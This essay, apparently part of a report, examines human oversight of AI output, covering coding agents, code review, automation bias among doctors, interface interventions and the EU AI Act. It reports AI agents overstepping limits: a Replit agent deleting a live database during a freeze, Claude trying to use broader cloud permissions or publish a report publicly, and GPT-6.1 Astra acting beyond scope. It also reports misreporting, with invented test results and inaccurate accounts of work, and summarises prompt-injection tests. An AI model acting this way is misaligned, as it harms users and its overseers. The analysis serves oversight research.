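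The tests count as verification in the strict sense because they existed before the translation and did not depend on the agents' opinion of their own work. The reviewing agents gave weaker evidence because they were copies of the model that wrote the code and could miss the same errors.

Sumner's account calls for some caution because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using an Anthropic model before its release. But outsiders can check some of it. He reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison found signs of this in his own copy (Willison (2026)).

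Sumner had also written the first version of Bun himself, and he read much of the translation side by side with the original, so he could recognise an empty placeholder as a cheat. Bun therefore shows that an expert can supervise far more code than he can read, which is close to Baratella's version of the tool argument. It doesn't show that someone without Sumner's knowledge could have done the same.

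### What the tests missed

By July 2026 the Bun team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

In one case, a line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list. In Zig the whole line always runs. The Rust version used a kind of check that runs during development but that the compiler removes from the version it builds for users. Removing the check also removed the step that added the file, so the program worked for developers and failed for some users.

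In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently none of the 60,624 tests did.

A test covers only the situations somebody thought to include, and it can require the wrong result, as the faulty benchmark problems did. Bun's tests were unusually good because the old version already defined what the new one should do. Someone who asks an agent for an entirely new program has no such standard. They may ask the agent to write the tests too, but if the agent has misunderstood the task, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding, and the program can pass them.

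In addition to the tests, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and set up a system that feeds random input to parts of Bun around the clock. After 100 billion runs, this system had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from ordinary-language requests. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent deleted his live database during a declared freeze on changes. It had also produced fake data and invented test results, according to the summary of reports in the AI Incident Database's *Replit*.

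The agent then made things worse by replying that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). In a post quoted by LatestLY, he wrote that "the rollback did work". Asking the agent whether the data could be saved, like asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, meant relying on the system that had made the error.

SFist (2025) reports that the agent also output an apology of sorts, which described it as having "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure of judgment". A person might give these reasons, and a user who accepts them from an agent may conclude that it needs a sterner warning, although Lemkin's warnings had already failed.

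He had instructed the agent to show him commands before running them, but it did not show him this one, so he could hardly have seen the deletion itself in time. His instruction was only more text for the model to process and did not remove the agent's access to the database.

Before the deletion, though, he could have found out without reading any code whether the agent could reach the live data, and whether a backup existed and could be restored. Replit's description of its rollback feature, quoted by The Stack, included database changes but referred to the "development environment", so a user might have been unsure whether live data counted. Trying the feature on unimportant data would have settled the question. A user who doubts reported test results can also run the tests and look at the output.

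All of this is operating knowledge, so the case doesn't show that Lemkin needed to understand language models. But a beginner might not know to ask these questions. Software companies commonly keep a separate copy of a database for development, and people learn this by working in software, not by using an agent.

Lemkin accepted the comparison with tools up to a point. "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool," he wrote, but he asked how anyone could use it for a live business if it ignored orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes protect users who have never heard of the problem, as a recall protects drivers.

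### More code than people can review

As another safeguard, companies usually have colleagues review each change to a program before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this safeguard at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

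The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Across the company, the number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
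| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 at the end. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, and fixes were not unusually common in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets.

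The reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than their colleagues' code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. People probably reviewed less because there was too much to review and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%, but it had already been only about 50% for this group before such agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made together with AI were accepted without explicit review. Contributors with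 little responsibility for a project got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did.

Developers say they are more careful than this. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) asked 119 software practitioners whether they would be comfortable using AI-written code in live systems without human review. Most said no, a minority said yes, and a smaller group would do it only for non-critical tasks. The sample was not representative, and people who are uncomfortable with unreviewed code may still approve it when they are busy. About half the respondents also said they often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, which leaves them with fewer independent sources for catching its mistakes.

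### What someone who cannot program can check

He et al. cite research in which mostly experienced developers were still the ones able to evaluate and debug AI-written code. People who can't program must therefore judge a program by what it does, which they can sometimes do well.

The treasurer of a sports club might ask an agent for a web page that calculates membership fees. The treasurer knows what each member should pay and can work out a few fees by hand. If the program gets one member in 50 wrong, checking ten members at random will find a mistake only about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The treasurer can do better, without understanding code, by using knowledge of the club to choose awkward cases, such as a member who joined mid-year or paid twice.

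The treasurer can also limit any damage by giving the agent a copy of the membership list instead of the original, withholding the club's bank password, and restoring a backup once to be sure it works. They can ask for a plan in ordinary language before the agent starts.

But some faults don't show in use. The page might calculate every fee correctly and still let anyone read another member's address by changing a number in the web link, which the treasurer might never think to try. A program for one person's use can do little harm this way, but somebody who understands security should check any program that holds other people's data or money, just as a homeowner who can safely drill a hole for a shelf still calls an electrician to rewire the house.

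### Doing more than the task

Coding agents sometimes go beyond their assignment. A drill may slip or hit a water pipe, but it doesn't finish one hole and start on the next wall. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. In another case, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. A classifier blocked both actions. A hurried user might have approved either one, because each would have served the task in some sense.

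OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. It shelved the release in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in tests the model carried on without asking the user and sometimes used outside services when that could be unsafe.

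The model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. This matters most to people who don't read code, because the agent's summary may be all they read. OpenAI's testers found the fault before release, so users did not have to find it themselves.

It's hard to train this behaviour away without making agents less useful. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks that earlier models abandoned too soon, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within bounds. A user who asks an agent to fix a website wants it to get past small obstacles without asking 50 questions, but may not decide which obstacles count as small until the agent reaches one.

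Other people can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it opens, which the model may follow as if they came from the user. Trajectory Labs, a company, tested this with 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its product, so the ranking may not last. In both products, users contributed little to the protection, which came from the model and the checks around it.

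Locked-down permissions and separate databases work even when the user isn't watching or nobody can explain the model's behaviour. They can't cover every case, because an agent that isn't allowed to change anything is of little use. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People can do this only if they can tell what a command will do.

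## Trained doctors and changed interfaces: attempts to improve reliance

A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis is in a better position than someone asked to approve a command they can't read, because the doctor knows medicine and can compare the suggestion with the patient's symptoms. A doctor who has also learned how language models go wrong would seem to have all the operating knowledge that users need, according to the tool argument.

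Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. Half could consult GPT-4o's original recommendations, which contained no errors. The other half could consult a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

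Three physicians, who didn't know which group each doctor was in, graded the doctors' reasoning on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

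The advice was flawed in only three of the second group's six cases. If these doctors did as well as the others on the three sound cases, their first choice was right about 62% of the time on the flawed ones. Some may have chosen correctly only because they never looked at the recommendation.

### What the missing groups would have shown

The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give sound advice to some doctors in each group and flawed advice to the rest. The trial does show that flawed advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training.

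The trial also had no group of doctors working without AI. If the same doctors would have averaged 80% on their own, sound advice would have raised their score by about 5 points and the flawed set would have lowered it by about 7, so only part of the gap between the groups would be harm. The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the published result reports 44.

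Every participant was a qualified doctor, so the trial can't show how much protection experience gives, either. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the scale radiologists use to report how suspicious an image looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

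| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong but almost none when they were right. This supports Baratella's view that users should know the work. But even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, although the suggestion was only a category, with no fluent text. According to the review, it is plausible that language models make the problem worse, but it found no study that tested this directly.

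Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without help from a chatbot, PreA. A statistical classifier was barely better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But the notes would also have been similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, and because nobody had planted errors, the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught any.

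### Do people who know more about AI judge it better?

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, found signs of the reverse. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. They solved about 13 on average, three more than people in an earlier study solved without AI, but they overestimated their own score by four. Participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire judged their results less accurately. Those with more technical knowledge were more confident and less precise.

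A second study with 452 people, which offered money for accurate self-assessment and included a group without AI, found the same pattern.

People who do badly on such tests usually overestimate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. This effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Much of everyone's work came from the same system, which may have made a person's own skill affect the score less.

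These results don't directly measure overreliance, since someone can misjudge a total score and still have checked each answer. But a person who thinks 17 answers are right when only 13 are has little reason to check more. The link with AI literacy is only a correlation, and people rated their own abilities on the questionnaire. Someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may overrate their test results for the same reason.

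Other research supports this suspicion. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a workshop that improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. The students' ratings of their own knowledge and habits predicted neither how they used the model nor how well they did, and the workshop hardly changed those ratings. So a course can change what people do without changing how competent they think they are, and a survey of their opinions would miss the change in behavior.

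*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that link low AI literacy to overreliance and to being misled by hallucinations. This can be consistent with what Fernandes and colleagues found. Learning that ChatGPT invents cases would have helped Schwartz a great deal, but further knowledge of how models work may add more confidence than skill, particularly if it doesn't include how often a model fails at the task.

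Xia and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who used generative AI in their jobs. Some took pride in removing signs of AI from their work and saw this as proof of their professional expertise. The researchers concluded that hiding AI use leaves fewer opportunities to learn from colleagues. People who hide their use of a chatbot can't easily warn colleagues about the mistakes they found.

### Guidance or trial and error

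Users can also try to learn a system's limits by experimenting, as Holtgrave's painter did. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026), 17 artists and hobbyists each did some tasks by trial and error and others with Peek-Box, a comic-style guide that the researchers wrote without technical jargon. The guide outlined how image generators learn patterns from labelled pictures and why their images may leave out part of a request.

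At the start, ten of the 17 agreed that they understood how such tools work inside, but their explanations suggested otherwise. Five said the tools search the web and combine the pictures they find, and another five said the tools retrieve pictures from a stored collection. When an image came out wrong, several blamed the wording of their request and did not consider that the model might be at fault.

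Sixteen of the 17 participants said the guide helped them understand how the system turns text into images. One had believed that every detail added to a request would add detail to the picture. When the system missed her instruction to zoom in, she used the guide's explanation that the system may give some words priority over others. The guide's rough account of the mechanism gave her useful knowledge about operating the system.

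On five-point scales, participants rated their satisfaction at 3.91 with guidance and 3.36 without it, and their confusion at 2.33 with guidance and 2.68 without it. These ratings did not measure performance, and nobody tested whether participants became better at noticing the system's faults. Many participants still preferred to experiment because they felt guidance could limit their creativity.

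That preference makes sense for pictures, because an artist can see whether the result is good. But most of these people had used image generators before, and that practice had left them with false ideas about where the images came from. The same mistake is more dangerous with a chatbot, as Schwartz found.

### Explanations and links to sources

Other researchers try to improve reliance by changing the interface instead of the user. Passi and colleagues reviewed this work for Microsoft in 2024. Until then, most experiments on reliance had used specialised systems, such as programs that sort cases into categories. Language models, by contrast, usually output supporting details along with an answer, and some add links.

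Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both features. They asked 308 US adults eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from Theta, the fictitious model that Chen and colleagues also used later. Theta was right half the time. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

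The first two columns of figures below are the experiment's results. The other two show how many final answers would be correct if people accepted and rejected Theta's answers at these rates.

| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Rejected when wrong | Final answers correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | If Theta is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
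| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong, and discouraged further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation.

Links worked better because they led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Those who clicked also took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes per question compared with 1.08.

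Discouragingly, when Theta was wrong, 63% of the people who opened a link still gave the wrong answer. The researchers had checked that the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages. Fake or irrelevant links could do harm, because several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

The last column shows how much accuracy people lose by rejecting good advice. With a system that is right 95% of the time, links would raise the share of correct final answers by 6.4 points, and 5.9 of those points would come from people accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. People would probably trust such a system more than they trusted Theta, so these figures are only a rough guide.

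Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. They accepted fewer of those with contradictory explanations, but still 69.7%, even though they could have refuted these answers without opening a link.

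Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Many, especially those who knew little about language models, thought ChatGPT's explanations showed how it had reached its answers. Three who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one pointed out that developers train models to produce text that looks like an explanation. In this study, people who knew more about AI did have a more accurate view, but the researchers didn't measure whether they made better decisions.

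### When an explanation lets the user check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already offered a reason why explanations so often disappoint. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does. It compares such tasks to NP-complete problems, like large sudokus, which may take extremely long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

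Suppose that every maze in a set has a path, that a person can solve 70% of them in the time available, and that a system draws a valid path for 60%. The person accepts the valid paths at a glance and attempts the remaining 40% alone. If they solve 70% of those, they finish 88% of the mazes, more than either the person or the system would alone. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance, and it's possible here even though the system is worse at mazes than the person.

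Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed did not let people verify the system's answer. For example, a system that judges whether a hotel review is fake might highlight the words that most influenced its judgment. An engineer could use the highlights to find a fault in the system, but a reader can't use them to establish that the review is fake. Even a perfectly accurate account of how the system reached its judgment would not help the reader do this, so Fok and Weld consider such accuracy largely irrelevant to individual decisions.

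They list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the system's recommendation, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

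This pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known. They counted written rationales as verifiable in some studies and not in others. A stricter test would have other people sort the explanations before seeing the results.

The results of the later experiment with Theta mostly fit the thesis. Theta was right half the time, and in a pilot study people on their own got each of these questions right less than half the time. Participants scored above 50% only when they had links they could use to check the answer. With an explanation alone, they scored 47.7%. The margins are small, though, and Kim and colleagues did not set out to compare people with Theta in this way.

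Their results also show that people may not check an answer even when an explanation makes checking possible, a problem the thesis leaves out. The unopened links and the contradictory population figures are evidence of this. Presentation probably matters too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of physicians working on published image cases with GPT-4's help, attributes its main effects to the format of the explanation.

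No explanation could have let the doctors in Pakistan verify a diagnosis the way a drawn path lets someone verify the solution to a maze. A doctor can confirm a reason given for a diagnosis, such as a fever, but a list of reasons doesn't prove the diagnosis, and the decisive test result may not arrive for days. Fok and Weld include medicine among the fields where the usual explanations don't let people verify an answer.

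### Stated uncertainty and warning lights

If users can't verify every answer, an interface might still show them which ones to doubt. It can add expressions of uncertainty to a model's answer or mark the uncertain parts of the text. Kim and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with these methods, some kinds of uncertainty information improved reliance and others did not.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a stronger signal on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors received six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The design partly repeats the earlier trial, but here both groups received the flawed advice. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for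 each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

Doctors with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that changing the interface can help trained professionals who receive bad advice. The result also goes beyond Fok and Weld's thesis, which concerns explanations. A red light can prompt a doctor to reconsider a case, even though it doesn't let the doctor verify the diagnosis.

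The doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The errors were also unusually easy for other models to catch, because the researchers had inserted them. A model's own errors may be harder to catch this way, because models from different companies may make the same mistake and rate it green.

Warnings would also be less reliable in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. Suppose a red light appears for 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, as in the trial, where three of the six cases were flawed, nine in ten red lights mark wrong answers. If only 5% are wrong, 1,000 answers produce 45 correct red lights and 95 false ones, so about two in three warnings are false. Doctors who learn this may start to ignore the warnings, or may reject good advice because of them. Anthropic's paid testers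 became less likely to reject a dangerous command as they handled more requests, but a trial with six cases is too short to show whether doctors would similarly respond less to the traffic lights over time.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Longer texts need a more precise warning, since a reader can't do much with the knowledge that a ten-page report contains an error somewhere. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment that researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture ran with Accenture's business research staff. They tested a tool that highlights possible errors and omissions in text from a language model. The highlighting was meant to add some friction, so that people would not accept the text without thinking. It could increase accuracy without making the work take significantly longer.

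This result is attractive because people usually object that checking takes too much time. It comes from professionals doing a task close to their normal work, so it is more relevant to offices than a result from a quiz about Brazil. But there may still be a difference in time even if it wasn't statistically significant, and a few extra minutes per document would add up in a large company.

How much highlighting helps also depends on how well the tool chooses the passages. Suppose a report contains 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and a reader who checks a sample without help finds four of the errors. A tool then highlights 15 statements, including seven of the errors. If the reader checks only those 15 and recognises six errors, they have found more errors with less work. If the tool had highlighted only three errors, the reader could have found at most three by checking the highlighted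 statements. They might also trust the unmarked statements more than before, although nobody had checked them.

Kim and colleagues suggest having software find and highlight contradictions, which depends less on knowing the truth. At least one of the contradictory statements must be wrong, so the warning is reliable even if the software can't identify which one. This method would have flagged the two population figures in the answer about Brazil, but it would miss an invented case whose details are consistent.

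### Making the user answer first

Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it, starting from the system's answer and adjusting it too little. An interface can prevent this by hiding the system's answer until the user has given one. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a diagnostic system on this principle and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then generated a synthesis.

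When a doctor and an AI system answer independently, their disagreements help reveal errors. Suppose the doctor is right in 85% of cases and the system in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, both are right in 76.5, exactly one is right in 22, and both are wrong in 1.5. The doctor can concentrate on the cases where the answers differ, and will overlook an error only if both have made the same mistake. If the doctor reads the system's answer first and adopts it, the two answers will agree even when the system is wrong.

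But disagreement doesn't show who is right. In this example, the system is right in 13.5 of the 22 disputed cases and the doctor in 8.5, so a doctor who always deferred to the system would discard 8.5 correct diagnoses. The doctor still needs another test, a colleague's opinion or more time to decide who is right.

Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered before talking to the adviser, and many still gave up correct answers that they had been sure of. Answering first clearly wasn't enough to prevent this. It may still have helped, but there was no comparison with people who heard the advice first.

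Writing down an answer first also gives people an estimate to compare with the system's output, a check that Inframethodology recommends to students who use spreadsheets. The more careful participants in the study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues also thought about the task before consulting the chatbot. But they chose to work that way, and an interface that forces everyone to do so might mostly produce careless first answers.

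The main drawback of answering first is the time it takes, because the person has to do much of the work they wanted the system to do. A hospital may accept this for difficult diagnoses, where the AI then serves as a second opinion, but an office worker who wants a summary of a long report will not agree to write one first. The rule also does little for people who use a chatbot because they know nothing about a subject. Someone who has no idea whether their insurance covers a cancelled flight can type a guess, but they will have no reason to stick with it when the chatbot gives a different answer.

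## The EU AI Act and its demand that overseers understand

Most organisations can choose how much help to give the people who check an AI system's output, but European law will soon limit that freedom for some uses. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. One of these duties is human oversight, so lawmakers had to decide what an overseer needs to know.

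The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that start date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

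Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that buys a ranking system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to follow the oversight rules. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model, that may count as a significant change and end the exemption.

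### What an overseer must be able to do

The oversight rules are in Article 14, which the Omnibus left unchanged. The "provider", who makes the system, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column of the table shows what each requires in practice.

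| Overseers must be able to | What they need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowledge of what it does and when it fails |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely on output automatically (automation bias) | Knowledge of their own habits |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge of what a score or ranking means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority, and knowledge of the work |
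| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | A control that works |

Almost all of this is operating knowledge. A recruiter can know that a system ranks people with career breaks too low without knowing which of its internal numbers cause this. The third item comes closest to knowledge of mechanism, since the tools for interpreting an output may include explanations of how the system produced it. But overseers only have to take into account the tools that are available. The lawmakers therefore accepted something close to premise 2 of the tool argument, that operating knowledge is enough for safe use.

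Other articles of the Act deal with how overseers get the knowledge they need. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 26 requires the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, to follow these instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

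Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers thought the stricter rule was too burdensome, particularly for small companies. The change matters more for an office worker using a chatbot than for an overseer of a high-risk system, who will still need the competence that Article 26 requires. Article 4 is usually the only one of these four articles that applies to the office worker.

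The Act's division of duties resembles the one for cars. The maker is responsible for the design, and the person in charge is responsible for watching what happens. But the state tests drivers before it licenses them, while employers will judge for themselves whether their overseers are competent.

### A recruiter with 400 applicants

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job, half from men and half from women. A system built on a language model scores them all and shows a recruiter the 20 with the highest scores.

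The provider must know how accurate the rankings are and for which kinds of job, and put this in the instructions. The employer must choose a recruiter who understands those limits and has the authority to overrule the system. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

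The recruiter can easily check the 20 applications on the shortlist. If the job requires a driving licence and a shortlisted applicant has none, somebody who knows the job will see the error. But the people whom the system wrongly rejected are among the other 380. If ten of those 380 deserved a place, a recruiter who read 20 rejected applications at random would have only about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A recruiter who found one would not know whether it was an isolated mistake.

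Discrimination is even harder to notice. If the shortlist has 12 men and 8 women, the recruiter can conclude very little, because a fair draw would produce at least 12 men about a quarter of the time. If the pattern continued over 50 similar vacancies, the shortlists would contain 600 men and 400 women, which chance could not plausibly explain. The employer would then have to find out whether the men were better qualified or the system favoured them. A recruiter who handles a few vacancies a year will never see this pattern, just as a driver can't see the crash record of a fleet, so the employer has to collect the figures and show them to the recruiter.

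*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for companies that use AI in recruitment. One question is whether people oversee the process after each critical step or only at the end. In this example, a recruiter who checks only at the end sees 20 good candidates and has no reason to suspect a problem. Another question is which anomalies the overseers must be told about, and how.

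There may also be no agreed standard for a fair ranking. A provider might test its system against a statistical measure, such as whether men and women reach the shortlist at equal rates. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that European discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. Since Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, the recruiter cannot simply adopt the provider's measure and needs to know some discrimination law. The recruiter's performance is also harder to measure without an agreed standard, because nobody can count the wrong rankings a recruiter rejects until people agree which rankings are wrong.

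### Chatbots at home and at work

Most everyday uses of chatbots fall outside the high-risk rules. The German technology association VDE notes that the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity". Someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a holiday has no legal duty to oversee it, and the chatbot's maker has no duty under Article 14 to make oversight possible.

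Many workplace uses, such as drafting emails or summarising reports, also fall outside these rules. Whether the rules apply depends on the purpose, so they can cover one use of a model and not another. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers general questions from staff with a system that ranks job applicants. It warns companies that saying "It is just a chatbot" does not replace a legal analysis.

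An organisation that uses a general AI system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, with all the maker's duties. A recruiter could bring this about in a few minutes by pasting 400 CVs into a general chatbot and asking for the best 20. The recruiter's employer would then have to vouch for a system it had neither built nor tested. The original maker must help, for instance by sharing what it knows about the system's limitations and typical failures, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

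The high-risk duties therefore depend mainly on how much harm a system could do, and very little on how hard its errors are to notice. These priorities are reasonable, since an employer using such a system can shut hundreds of people out of a job. But people who consult a chatbot at home must still work out its limits themselves.

### The case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that hardly any evidence supports the assumption that people can do what such laws expect of them. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidelines, including the draft AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

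In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule the programs that assess defendants, they often do so to detain people whom the program would have released. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and others in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

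Green also finds Bainbridge's irony in government, where agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. The argument applies to predictions, since a judge has no quick way to verify that a defendant will commit another crime. But it is too general, because people can often check an answer they could not have produced, such as a path through a maze.

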